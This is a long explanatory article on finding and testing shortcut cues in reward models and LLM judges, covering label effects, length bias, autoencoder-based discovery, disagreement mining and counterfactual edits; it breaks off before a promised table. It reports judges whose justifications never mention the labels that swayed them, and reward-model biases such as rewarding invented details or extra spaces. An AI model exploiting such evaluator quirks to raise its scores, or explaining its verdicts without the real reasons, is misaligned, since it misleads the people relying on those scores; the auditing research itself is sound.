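# Detecting shortcut cues in automated evaluators with held-out audit sets and broader discovery data

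## What a shortcut cue is and why two kinds of data are needed to detect it

An automated evaluator is a model that scores or compares the outputs of other models. Developers use evaluators to rank systems on benchmarks, to pick the best of several candidate answers, and to provide the score that a model is trained to increase. Human graders are slow and expensive, so evaluators now do most of this work. But an evaluator can respond to features of an answer that have little to do with its quality, such as its length, its formatting or the name of its supposed author. Auditing an evaluator means finding out which features these are and how much they affect its judgments.

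### Preference pairs, reward models and LLM judges

The basic unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of two answers to one prompt and a label that marks one as better. Suppose the prompt asks for the dot product of (−3, 5) and (−2, 1). One answer multiplies the matching entries, adds the results and gets 11. The other loses a minus sign and gets −1. The label marks the first answer as better.

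A reward model learns from many such pairs to give any single answer a score. Its input is a question together with an answer, and its output is one number that should reflect how helpful the answer is, as *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) puts it. Training usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, which *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) also takes as its starting point. If $r(q, y)$ is the score for answer $y$ to question $q$, the probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

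$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid q) = \sigma\big(r(q, y_1) - r(q, y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. If the correct dot product scores two points more than the wrong one, the formula gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labels. Nothing in the procedure specifies why the better answer is better, so anything that tends to separate winners from losers in the pairs can find its way into the score.

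An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to grade answers. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two common forms, in which the judge either scores one answer against stated criteria or picks the better of two. Given both dot-product answers, a judge would return the number of the better one, often with a sentence or two of justification, whereas a reward model returns only a score.

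### Three claims behind the word "shortcut"

A cue is any describable feature of an answer or its presentation. A shortcut cue is one that affects the evaluator's verdict without bearing on the quality the evaluator should measure. Many papers call this a bias. Calling length a shortcut cue involves three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that long answers tend to get high scores in the data, that the verdict depends on length, and that it should not.

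A correlation between a feature and a judge's scores shows that the two vary together in the data, but not that the judge relies on the feature. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy (roughly, flattery and undue agreement) in Google's Gemini models, reports that LLM judges gave longer responses higher sycophancy scores. The rank correlation was 0.18 across 1,200 responses and reached 0.55 within one category of prompts. The judges may be responding to length itself, or longer responses may contain more flattery, since praise takes words. In another category the correlation was negative because the most sycophantic replies were short and effusive. This is evidence against a pure length effect, but it does not establish which explanation is correct.

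In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) built a case with a known answer by adding typos to film reviews that begin with a vowel. They then compared the average reward for those reviews with the average for the rest. An opening vowel appeared to lower the reward, but the reward model was reacting to the typos.

To show that the verdict depends on a cue, an investigator has to change the cue and hold everything else fixed. Reber and colleagues write this as an average treatment effect,

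$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\big]$$

where $R$ is the reward, $X$ the prompt, and $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are versions of one response with and without the cue. The size of this change is the evaluator's reliance on the cue. For several well-known reward models they found much smaller effects of length by this measure than by plain comparison of averages, and suggested that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of the plain comparison. That does not hold everywhere. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, varied length on purpose and found significant effects in all five of the reward models they tested.

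Association and dependence can also differ within a single study. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, asked ten models to choose 20 story ingredients from a pool of 200, then had the same models judge the selections on a seven-point scale. With no labels shown, seven of the ten gave their own selections a higher average score. But some models made better selections than others. Kimi K2.6 showed the largest gap in its own favour, and nearly every other judge also rated its selections highly. After the researchers adjusted for selection quality and each judge's strictness, and dropped two judges that gave almost everything the same marks, the average preference for own work was 0.003 points. Labelling a selection "your own selection" raised its score by 0.29 to 0.57 points, depending on the criterion, compared with naming another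 language model as the source, regardless of which model had made it. The judges' scores therefore clearly depended on being told the work was their own, although the judges showed no detectable preference for their own work when it was unlabelled.

Neither result shows that the dependence is wrong. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) use "bias" for any systematic shift that an attribute causes in a model's decisions, and leave open whether the shift is inappropriate. One of the attributes they found in hiring decisions was Spanish fluency, which is a qualification for a job dealing with Spanish-speaking customers but irrelevant to many other jobs.

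Length is the standard example because it can either reflect an answer's quality or act as a shortcut. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often want detail and sometimes ask for it. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 as a judge favoured detailed answers over ordinary ones and ordinary ones over concise ones. But when they lengthened an answer by pasting the same text three times, it lost more often than the original. Most of the advantage of long answers in their experiments came from the extra information. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) likewise treats part of the correlation between length and reward as reflecting real content, which no correction should remove.

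In some tasks, extra words add nothing. Hu and colleagues describe a prompt that asks whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4 chose a reply with hundreds of words of deliberation, while human raters chose the short one. School mathematics gives a clearer test because padding a correct solution leaves it correct. Fein and colleagues compared wrong solutions (184 words on average) with correct ones in two versions, one of about 171 words and one of about 477. Their standard allowed reward models to consider length, but with correctness held fixed, wordiness alone should not lead a model to prefer a wrong answer. An older reward model did no better than chance when the correct solution was of ordinary length, but picked it far more often when it was long. Several newer ones preferred a concise wrong answer to a long right one, which Fein and colleagues link to training data curated against verbosity.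 A length shortcut can therefore favor either long or short answers, so a claim of "length bias" needs to specify the task and the reference standard used to decide which verdict is right.

### The Silent Judge experiment

Author and date labels make a cleaner test than length because a label can change while the answer stays the same. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) used 100 pairs from ELI5, a collection of long Reddit explanations, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were the judges. Each prompt included one invented sentence about each text, such as "Response 2 was written recently (in 2025)." Other labels dated the text to 1950 or attributed it to a human, a human expert, a language model or an unknown source. The researchers ran every pair twice, swapping the labels but keeping the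 texts in the same order, so that a general tendency to pick the first text would cancel out.

GPT-4o picked the first ELI5 answer in 72% of pairs when that answer had the 2025 label and the second had the 1950 label, and in 42% when the labels were reversed. This 30-point difference is the verdict shift. The table gives the shifts that Marioriyad and colleagues report, in percentage points towards the first-named label in each comparison.

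| Data | Judge | 2025 over 1950 | Human over LLM | Human over unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELI5 | GPT-4o | 30 | 4 | 7 |
| ELI5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 | 6 | 3 |
| LitBench | GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 14 |
| LitBench | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4 | 22 | 6 |

An "expert" label had a larger effect than a human label. On ELI5, it shifted GPT-4o's judgments by 18 points relative to an "unknown" label. Across all these conditions, the judges' written justifications cited clarity, fluency or completeness and never mentioned a label.

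The paper defines the shift as the share of verdicts that flip, but its figures are differences in how often the judge picked the first text, so flips in opposite directions cancel out. A shift of 30 points means that at least 30 of the 100 verdicts changed. A shift of 3 or 4 points is a net change of three or four pairs, which is weak evidence for any ranking of labels. Whether the date should count is also debatable. A scientific explanation from 1950 may well be out of date, and a reader who could not check it might reasonably discount it. Marioriyad and colleagues hold that a faithful judge should ignore who wrote an answer and when. That seems right for a judge that has the full text and is told to assess correctness and clarity, but it is an assumption they bring to the experiment.

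*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, February 2026) extended the design to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The shifts were often larger than before. Claude 3 Haiku moved 71 points towards the newer label on LitBench, and Qwen3-235B moved 74 points towards "educated" authors. Gender and ethnicity labels had no consistent effect.

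Most judges again mentioned the labels rarely or never, but on ELI5 Gemma 3 27B mentioned the date in 46% of its justifications and Qwen3-235B in 57%. Both judges' verdicts still shifted by more than 30 points. Qwen3-235B also mentioned the ethnicity labels in 46% of its ELI5 justifications, but those labels hardly changed its verdicts. How often a judge mentions a cue is therefore not a reliable measure of how much it relies on that cue.

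These judges are old by now, but the effect has outlived them. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon score four documents under six filenames, 152 times for each combination. Naming an AI model as the source moved the average score by only 0.1 to 0.2 points out of ten. Averages hid larger effects in single documents, though. With Gemini 4 Argon, a file "from Chen" scored 0.24 points above the same file "from Sergey" when it held an exam answer, and 0.35 points below when it held a book extract. (Popov asked for a number and nothing else, so the study is no guide to what these models would have written in explanation.)

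Sensitivity to labels also depends on the task. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people and three models to rate the logic of news comments, some of which were fallacious. People were much more lenient towards fallacies in comments labelled "written by human". The models' ratings were largely stable, including those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge that shifted 22 points on LitBench when human and LLM labels were swapped.

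Asking a judge about its biases is not a reliable way to detect reliance on a cue, and neither is reading its justifications, for the reasons above. Arcuschin and colleagues met the same problem in a loan-approval task. A sentence about the applicant's religion changed some of Claude Sonnet 4's decisions, but the model's explanations cited religion in only about 12% of the cases where the decision flipped. However, Ye and colleagues found that a judge's explanations sometimes openly credited an answer for its citations, even fake ones. They also prompted models directly to look for possible biases in judging material. GPT-4-Turbo identified verbosity in 90% of cases and Claude 3.5 in all of them, though both identified overlooked fallacies in only about half. But spotting that an answer is padded is a different task from reporting whether the padding decided the verdict. Models' answers to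 such questions can suggest what to test, but auditors have to look for reliance in the verdicts themselves.

### A discovery corpus and an audit set

Looking for cues in verdicts requires two kinds of data. A discovery corpus is a broad collection of prompts and answers that an investigator searches for candidate cues. An audit set is a smaller collection, usually from one domain, that the investigator keeps out of the search and uses to confirm or reject proposed cues.

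Variety matters most in the discovery corpus, because nobody can notice a cue that never appears or one that appears equally in every answer. For example, Marioriyad and colleagues matched the two answers in each ELI5 pair in the 2026 follow-up to within about 20% in length. That suits a test of author labels, but a search of those pairs for unknown cues would be unlikely to reveal a preference for long answers, however strong it was. To keep their inputs varied, Arcuschin and colleagues sorted them into ten clusters by meaning and drew three inputs from each before asking a language model to propose cues.

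An audit set has to resemble the material the evaluator will grade. Someone who wants to grade factual explanations with GPT-4o but audits it on short stories would measure a date effect of 16 points, when the effect on factual explanations is 30 points. The set also needs reliable labels. Fein and colleagues could distinguish a preference for long answers from a preference for correct ones only because they could check the mathematics. If the labels come from raters who prefer long answers, an evaluator that also prefers long answers will look accurate.

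The audit set must also be kept out of the search, because a search can turn up features that match an evaluator's preferences only by chance. Suppose an investigator tests 200 features of answers on 100 preference pairs, and none of the features influences the evaluator. Each feature will coincide with the winning answer in roughly half the pairs, but the luckiest will typically do so in 63 or 64. An investigator who searches for the most lopsided feature will find that one, and it will look convincing. The same 100 pairs can't confirm it, since it was chosen because those pairs happened to favour it. On 100 new pairs, it will most likely coincide with the winner in about 50. The data that made a real cue stand out will also tend to exaggerate its size, though to a lesser degree.

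Statisticians call this problem multiple testing. It returns if the investigator keeps choosing new cues after looking at results on the audit set, a practice known as adaptive reuse. Arcuschin and colleagues separated the two stages, using 30 inputs to suggest cues and between 766 and 2,500 to test each one. The language model that proposed the cues was also not given any of the decisions under study, so chance patterns in those decisions could not have influenced its suggestions.

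Fresh data only guards against chance findings. If reviews that open with a vowel contain more typos in the discovery corpus, an evaluator that responds to typos will also appear to respond to opening vowels. This false effect will reappear in an audit set from the same source, even a large one. Ruling it out requires counterfactual pairs, meaning two versions of the same text that differ as nearly as possible only in the cue.

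## Finding candidate cues in a broad corpus

A counterfactual pair can show whether an evaluator responds to a cue, but an auditor has to name the cue before writing the pair. Most audits have started from a short list of suspected cues, such as length, position and a judge's preference for its own work. Searching a discovery corpus can uncover cues that nobody suspected. The search uses answers and verdicts that the auditor often already has, and it produces short descriptions of candidate cues, such as "refuses the request", to test later.

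An auditor can begin with the ways in which the answers differ, or with the verdicts that people dispute.

### Sparse autoencoders on the difference between two answers

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) develops a method that starts from the answers and uses it to describe what people prefer in seven datasets of human feedback. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) then applies the method to LLM judges.

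Suppose a user asks how to open a lock without the key, and one answer explains how while another declines to help. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers (1,536 in the study of judges), and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Subtracting one list from the other cancels much of the topic, since both answers are about locks, and what remains mostly reflects the difference between helping and declining.

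Nobody can read such a list of differences directly, so a sparse autoencoder breaks it into parts. This is a small neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a limited stock of features, using only a few of them at a time. If $e(y)$ is the embedding of answer $y$, then

$$e(y_A) - e(y_B) \approx \sum_{j=1}^{32} a_j v_j$$

Each $v_j$ is a direction that the network learns from the whole corpus, and $a_j$ is the amount of that direction in this pair. Wedgwood and colleagues allowed 32 features, with about four active per pair on average and the other values of $a_j$ equal to zero. The sign of $a_j$ shows which answer has more of the property that feature $j$ stands for. If feature 7 stands for helping rather than declining, $a_7$ is positive when answer A helps and B declines, and negative when the roles are reversed.

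At this stage feature 7 is only a direction in a vector space. To name it, the researchers asked GPT-5.1 to describe how the answers differed in the five pairs where the feature was most strongly active. They then tested the description on 100 other pairs where the feature was strongly active. GPT-5-mini read the description and both answers, and chose the answer that fitted the description better, or neither. If the description is accurate, these choices should match the sign of $a_7$. The researchers counted a feature as interpretable only if the agreement was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold stricter in proportion to the number of tests.

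This check is fairly easy to pass. By a simple coin-flip calculation for 32 features, a name could pass if GPT-5-mini's choices matched the sign in about two-thirds of the 100 pairs. The check also ignores pairs in which the feature is only weakly active, so a name that passes is a rough label. For example, the name "formal tone" could pass even if the feature tracks long sentences, and an auditor who then edited only the tone would be testing the wrong cue.

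The verdicts come in last. None of the steps so far uses them, so the features describe how answers in the corpus differ, whether or not the evaluator cares. *What's In My Human Feedback?* draws the same line between the preferences a dataset is able to measure and the preferences its annotators actually express. To connect a feature to the verdicts, Wedgwood and colleagues take the pairs in which it is active and fit a logistic regression with two inputs, the feature's sign and the difference in length. They then compute

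$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i} \big(p_i^{+} - p_i^{-}\big)$$

where $n_j$ is the number of those pairs. For each pair $i$, $p_i^{+}$ is an answer's predicted chance of winning if the feature points towards it, and $p_i^{-}$ is its chance if the feature points away from it, with the difference in length left as it is. If the average chance rises from 48% to 54%, $\Delta_j$ is 6 percentage points.

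Wedgwood and colleagues describe this measure as holding the other features constant, but their formula adjusts only for length. If refusals also tend to be more formal, $\Delta_j$ for refusal will include some of the effect of formality. Like any comparison of existing answers, $\Delta_j$ measures association, which can be badly misleading, as the film reviews with typos show.

### What the method found in three judges

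Wedgwood and colleagues combined three collections of human preferences, Community Alignment, LMArena and PRISM, into 27,734 pairs. Their judges were GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash. Wedgwood and colleagues could train a single autoencoder on all three collections at once because each judge is the same evaluator in every dataset. Movva and colleagues had instead studied human annotators, whose tastes vary from one dataset to the next.

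They also removed every prompt with an objectively correct answer, reasoning that correctness would decide those verdicts and obscure other influences. Removing these prompts makes the search easier but prevents it from finding cues that lead a judge to choose a wrong answer, such as the preference for concise wrong solutions that Fein and colleagues found in some reward models.

The study compared five ways of extracting 32 features. The simplest was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the differences vary most. Two methods used sparse autoencoders on the differences. The other two first trained a neural network to predict the judge's verdicts, then extracted features from its last hidden layer. The table shows how many features got a name that passed the check, and how well all 32 together predicted each judge's verdicts, measured by AUC. Given one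 pair in which the judge chose A and another in which it chose B, AUC is the probability that the prediction leans further towards A for the first pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Method | Features with a valid name | AUC, GPT-5.1 | AUC, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AUC, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA on differences | 4 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Sparse autoencoder on differences | 18 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
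| Larger autoencoder, 32 best predictors kept | 7–17 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Supervised network, then PCA | 0–4 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Supervised network, then autoencoder | 4–6 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

The sparse autoencoder gave 18 usable names and PCA gave 4. The autoencoder lost almost no predictive performance. Sparsity is the likely reason for the additional names. Every pair has some value on every PCA direction, so one direction tends to mix several properties. The autoencoder can use only a few features per pair, so each feature has to be informative.

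The main weakness of the autoencoder's features is prediction, where they achieve only a third to a half of the supervised networks' advantage over guessing. Noise in the verdicts can't explain the gap, because the supervised networks predicted the same verdicts. A shortage of features doesn't fully explain it either, because choosing the 32 best predictors from 128 features raised the AUC by only 0.01 or 0.02. The 32 features therefore miss much of what drives these judges' verdicts, and 14 of them have no reliable name.

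Wedgwood and colleagues attribute the gap to nonlinearity, meaning that the effect of one property depends on others. But their supervised networks also received the prompt, while the autoencoder received only the difference between the answers. Some of the missing signal therefore probably comes from preferences that depend on the prompt. For example, if a judge strongly prefers numbered lists in how-to guides and strongly dislikes them in condolence letters, a list feature would show roughly zero preference overall. Some of the missing signal may also be real quality, which an auditor would not want to remove. The AUC can't separate these from shortcut cues, so it can't be used to estimate how many cues the search missed, but it does show that the 18 named features can't be assumed to be a complete inventory.

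The contrast with human data is odd. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an earlier workshop version of the work on human feedback, found that 5 to 10 concepts accounted for much of the preference signal in each of six datasets. Judges may weigh more things than people do, or give them weights that depend more on context. But the studies used different data and measures, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

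The judges agreed with people on 68% to 70.5% of pairs and with one another on about 82%. Several features help explain the difference. On answers that fulfil harmful or inappropriate requests instead of refusing, $\Delta_j$ was about 6 points lower for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 than for people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only judge to disfavour answers that took a personal stance without mentioning the limitations of AI. All three judges favoured answers built on concrete structures and measurable processes, while people leaned towards flexibility and uncertainty. On answers that framed a situation in terms of personal growth and resilience rather than emotion and empathy, $\Delta_j$ was at least 7 points higher for people than for any judge, although both groups disfavoured such answers overall.

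Not all of these differences count against the judges. Movva and colleagues found that LMArena users tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Relabelling the harmful examples improved safety by 37% with no loss of general performance. So some of the gap between judges and people on refusals reflects human votes that a developer would not want a judge to copy. The preference for measurable processes looks more like a shortcut cue, since it is hard to see why a more concrete answer should be better when a user asks about an uncertain situation. But that too depends on the prompt, which $\Delta_j$ doesn't take into account.

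The features can also split an apparently simple cue into more specific ones. GPT-5.1 chose answers from OpenAI models 12 percentage points more often than people did, which looks like favouritism towards its own family. But in about a quarter of the cases where it chose OpenAI's answer and people did not, the feature for fulfilling or refusing harmful requests was active. Part of the apparent favouritism may therefore be a preference for refusals, whichever model writes them. If so, an auditor would learn more from editing the refusals than from testing author labels.

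(The same method also turned up cues in legal and academic advice that the general corpus had not revealed.)

With some changes, the approach works for reward models. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) sorts preference pairs by whether a reward model ranks them correctly after training on them, and whether it still does when they are left out of its training data. It then uses autoencoder features to describe how the groups differ. In PRISM, the pairs that a model ranked correctly only when trained on them often had a very short preferred answer, sometimes a single word. This fits a reward model that prefers longer answers when it has not seen the pair, though the paper describes its conclusions as tentative. Sorting pairs by the model's mistakes makes the search more useful to an auditor, because a feature that is common among mistakes is more suspicious than one that is common overall.

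### Mining disagreements between people and judges

The other approach starts from such mistakes. When a judge and human raters disagree, something influenced one and not the other, whereas when they agree, they may have chosen the answer for the same good reason. Koo, Jung and colleagues (2026) built HUB-J on this idea in *Auditing the Judge*. The system extracts candidate cues from cases where the judge and people disagree. It then measures the strength of each cue on cases where they agree, by editing answers and recording whether the judge's decision changes.

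The split separates the cases that suggest a cue from those used to measure its strength. It also means that each edit starts from a case where people and the judge agree. For example, both might prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer, vaguer one. If the judge switches to the vaguer answer when it is reformatted as a list with the same content, people probably wouldn't endorse the new verdict.

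HUB-J drew on 1,830 unanimous mismatches between human assessments and model judgments from five public preference datasets, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026). The researchers measured how often adding each of five presentation features reversed a verdict. The mean rates were 28.6% for a comprehensive-list format, 19.6% for a focus on implementation, 15.4% for a professional tone, 8.3% for technical jargon and 7.9% for narrative structure. GPT-4o was especially sensitive to lists, which reversed 39.4% of its judgments. In a separate test on held-out cases, changing an answer's length reversed 36.6% of GPT-4o's judgments.

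Any rewrite can change the verdict in a close decision, so these reversal rates need to be compared with how often the judge reverses after a rewrite that adds no cue. If neutral paraphrases reversed 7% of verdicts, jargon and narrative structure would have almost no effect of their own, while lists would still have a large one. Some reversals could also occur because the rewrite improved the answer. Turning an answer into a "comprehensive list" may well add new points, and a focus on implementation gives the user something to act on.

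Koo and colleagues also used the measured strengths to correct the judges' preferences, by fitting a regression and subtracting each cue's estimated effect. EconoTimes reports that this corrected about 31.8% of bias-driven preference shifts. That is useful for a method that doesn't change the judge itself, but roughly two-thirds of the shifts remained. Adding up a fixed effect for each cue evidently accounts for only part of the cues' influence.

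Restricting the search to unanimous cases makes sense because an ordinary mismatch is weak evidence. If raters are evenly split on a pair, the majority label is close to a coin toss, and a judge with no bias will contradict it about half the time. Searching those pairs for patterns would mostly mean searching noise. Similarly, *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), a study of judges that grade code summaries and commit messages, found that scoring judges against a pooled human label often makes them appear to match or surpass people when the raters themselves disagree. Requiring unanimity among several judges also helps by filtering out the quirks of any single model. These restrictions leave fewer cases. In the corpus of Wedgwood and colleagues, GPT-5.1 contradicts the human label in about 8,300 pairs, but many of those are probably near-ties.

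Mining disagreements between a judge and human raters can't expose a bias they share. If both favor confident language equally, they will agree on the confident answer, and that pair will never enter the pool of mismatches. Worse, HUB-J's second stage treats such agreement as a sound verdict. Mining disagreements does find cues that affect judges and people differently, which matters a great deal when the judge is standing in for people. To find cues that mislead both, an auditor needs a different reference standard, such as checkable answers.

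### What limits recall

Recall is the share of an evaluator's real cues that a search finds. Nobody has a complete list of those cues, so researchers can't measure recall directly on an ordinary evaluator. But they can plant a cue and see whether the search proposes it.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, ran such a test on their own search method. It samples answers from several open models, scores them with a reward model and gives both the answers and the scores to an LLM, which proposes attributes that seem more common among the high scorers. The instructions don't mention bias, so as not to nudge the LLM towards biases it already knows from its training data. (In the full method, an evolutionary search then refines the proposals.)

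The researchers planted three cues that simple text patterns can detect: an opening such as "Sure" or "Certainly", section headers, and bulleted or numbered lists. They used one reward model as both the evaluator under audit and the reference judge. Whenever an answer contained the planted cue, they raised the evaluator's score by a fixed amount and lowered the judge's score by the same amount. They also added random noise to both scores to represent everything else that affects a verdict.

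For the "Sure" opening, Wang and colleagues kept the bonus fixed and increased the noise. The LLM could still propose the cue when the noise was far larger than the bonus, which may mean it was not really using the scores. They concluded that it was not strictly proposing attributes that separate high scores from low ones. Cheerful openings, headers and lists are also among the first things anyone would suggest on reading a chatbot's answers, so the test measures recall better for familiar cues than for strange ones.

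Proposals worked much better when substantial shares of the sampled answers had the cue and lacked it than when the cue was rare or nearly universal. Each point on the curve rests on only ten runs. Five successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 24% to 76%, so the experiment supports little beyond the curve's general shape.

We should expect that shape because, if a share $p$ of answers has a cue and the two answers in a pair are independent, they differ on the cue with probability $2p(1-p)$. This is 50% when half of all answers have the cue, but only about 10% when one in twenty or nineteen in twenty do. For a cue present in 1% of answers it is 2%, or roughly 550 of the 27,734 pairs in the general corpus. That is plenty for testing a cue that somebody has already named. But an autoencoder with 32 features will usually use them for differences that appear in thousands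 of pairs, and the few dozen answers given to an LLM may not include the cue.

The choice of representation also limits which cues can be found. An embedding of an answer's text leaves out everything around the answer, including its position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second answer in 61% of the pairs that Wedgwood and colleagues gave it, although the order was random, and no feature of the text could have shown this. Embeddings of meaning may also barely register small typographical changes. Wang and colleagues found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading reward model, had an odd bias toward extra spaces between words. They also tried sparse autoencoders in early experiments on reward models and found them less fruitful, though they still consider the approach viable.

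Asking an LLM for named reasons also leaves gaps, and these seem larger for LLM answers than for three other domains. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, had a model list reasons for choosing each of two options, condensed the reasons into a few named dimensions, and then located each dimension in embedding space. For moral dilemmas, films and wines, 10 to 15 dimensions captured 14% to 17% of the variation between options. For LLM answers, 15 dimensions captured 6%. The 6% figure somewhat exaggerates the problem, because the calculation compared answers drawn independently from the whole corpus, and much of the variation between those is presumably due to topic. But the 15 dimensions still captured only 14% of the variation that the best possible set of 15 directions would have captured, compared with 47% to 58% in the other domains.

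A broad corpus can hide a cue. When Wang and colleagues tested Skywork-V2-8B on 512 prompts from a wide mixture of sources, bold text was the only one of seven formatting features it favoured. On 64 requests for everyday how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists. Pooling the prompts had averaged that preference away, which is a reason to search a broad corpus one kind of prompt at a time, although this takes more work and leaves fewer answers for each search. Wang and colleagues did so for 20 topics and found candidate biases in 7 of them. They think it unlikely that they missed anything obvious and pervasive, but they don't claim to have found everything else. Jung and colleagues are working on a follow-up to HUB-J called BINGO, which optimises the search for diversity.

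## Testing whether the evaluator relies on a cue

To test a suspected cue, an auditor edits answers to add or remove it, then has the evaluator judge both versions.

### Two measures of reliance

The two versions form a counterfactual pair. Let $y^{+}$ be the version with cue $A$ and $y^{-}$ the version without it. For a reward model, Wang and colleagues measure reliance as the average difference in score,

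$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x, y^{+}) - R(x, y^{-})\big]$$

where $x$ is the prompt and the average runs over many prompts and answers. This is the treatment effect of Reber and colleagues under another name. An LLM judge that compares answers returns only a choice, so its measure is a win rate,

$$J(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[J(x, y^{+}, y^{-})\big]$$

where $J(x, y^{+}, y^{-})$ is 1 if the judge prefers the version with the cue, 0 if it prefers the other and 0.5 for a tie. A judge that doesn't care about the cue has a win rate of about 0.5.

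Suppose the cue is a bulleted list and an auditor has made four pairs.

| Pair | Score with list | Score without | Difference | Judge prefers | Value for $J(A)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 1.8 | +0.6 | no list | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.1 | list | 1 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 2.4 | +0.7 | tie | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.2 | +0.4 | no list | 0 |

The differences average 0.4, so $R(A)$ is 0.4. The last column averages 0.375, so the judge leans slightly against lists while the reward model leans towards them. (Four pairs are far too few to conclude anything, of course.)

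Reward scores have no natural unit, but the Bradley–Terry formula converts the gap between two scores into a probability of preferring one answer. A gap of 0.4 corresponds to a 60% chance of preferring the list. In one of the largest effects that Wang and colleagues report, adding specific invented details to answers about made-up events raised the score from Skywork-V2-8B by 2.52 points on average. A gap of that size corresponds to a 93% chance of preferring the version with invented details. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as the judge, preferred that version in only 16% of pairs.

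Wang and colleagues count a cue as a reward model bias when $R(A)$ is above zero and $J(A)$ is below 0.5, so the judge is their reference standard. Of the seventeen cues that reached their final test on unseen prompts, ten met both conditions with statistical significance.

Editing answers also makes it possible to test cues that rarely occur naturally. Almost none of the sampled answers had triple spaces between words, so comparing existing answers could not have measured a preference for them. In the last round of the search, inserting triple spaces raised the reward by 0.41 points on average, but the judge chose the version with triple spaces in 3% of pairs.

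Both measures are averages, so they can hide effects that cancel out, as when a reward model favours lists in how-to guides but not elsewhere. The win rate also comes from comparing two nearly identical texts, so it can pick up preferences too weak to matter much in practice. A judge that uses lists only to break ties would get a $J(A)$ of 1, yet it would never choose a wrong answer because of a list. To measure influence on ordinary comparisons, an auditor can add the cue to one of two different answers and count how often the verdict changes, as HUB-J did.

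### From a pattern in the data to a shift in prediction

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, follow cues from discovery to editing. They worked mainly with BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models that they trained as text classifiers. Earlier research had established which shortcuts each model uses, so they could check their results against those findings. The main task was natural language inference, in which the model decides whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "The shop is always open" contradicts "The shop never opens on Sundays".

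GPT-4o first reads small batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair of sentences. One pattern is true when the premise contains "always", "all" or "every" and the hypothesis contains "never", "none" or "no". Because the code checks whether a text has the cue, no language model has to. When Ravuru and Srivastava had Qwen3-32B check for the cues instead, it agreed with the code 94% of the time overall, but only 85% of the time on patterns that combined several conditions. After repairing faulty code and removing duplicates, they had 172 of the 625 patterns left.

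Ravuru and Srivastava next used the odds ratio to measure how strongly each pattern is associated with a label. Of the pairs with the "always" and "never" pattern, 83% were contradictions, or odds of about five to one. Of all pairs in the sample, a third were contradictions, or odds of one to two. Dividing the odds for pairs with the pattern by the odds for pairs without it gives an odds ratio of 10.01, the highest of any pattern selected. They kept only associations that also held up on a separate part of the data, with a correction for the number of tests, and selected ten patterns.

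An association in the training data doesn't show that the model learned it. As a quick screen, Ravuru and Srivastava looked at examples where the pattern and the correct label conflict. For example, "Every visitor gets a map" and "There is no charge for the map" have the pattern but don't contradict each other. A model that relies on the pattern will tend to answer "contradiction" more often on such pairs than on pairs without the pattern. All ten patterns passed this screen on both models. But a pattern could pass even if the model doesn't rely on it, because pairs with the pattern may also differ from the others in ways that make the model more likely to answer "contradiction".

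The edits did separate the patterns. GPT-4o rewrote each pair to remove the pattern while keeping the relation between the sentences the same. The code confirmed that the pattern was gone, and Qwen3-32B worked out the relation without seeing the intended label. If an edit failed either check, GPT-4o tried again with feedback. For each accepted edit, Ravuru and Srivastava computed

$$\Delta p = p(\text{label} \mid \text{edited pair}) - p(\text{label} \mid \text{original pair})$$

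for the label that goes with the pattern. If a model gives "contradiction" a probability of 90% before the edit and 80% after it, the shift is −10 percentage points. They counted a pattern as confirmed if the average fall was more than 3 points and statistically significant at the 1% level. The table shows six of the ten patterns.

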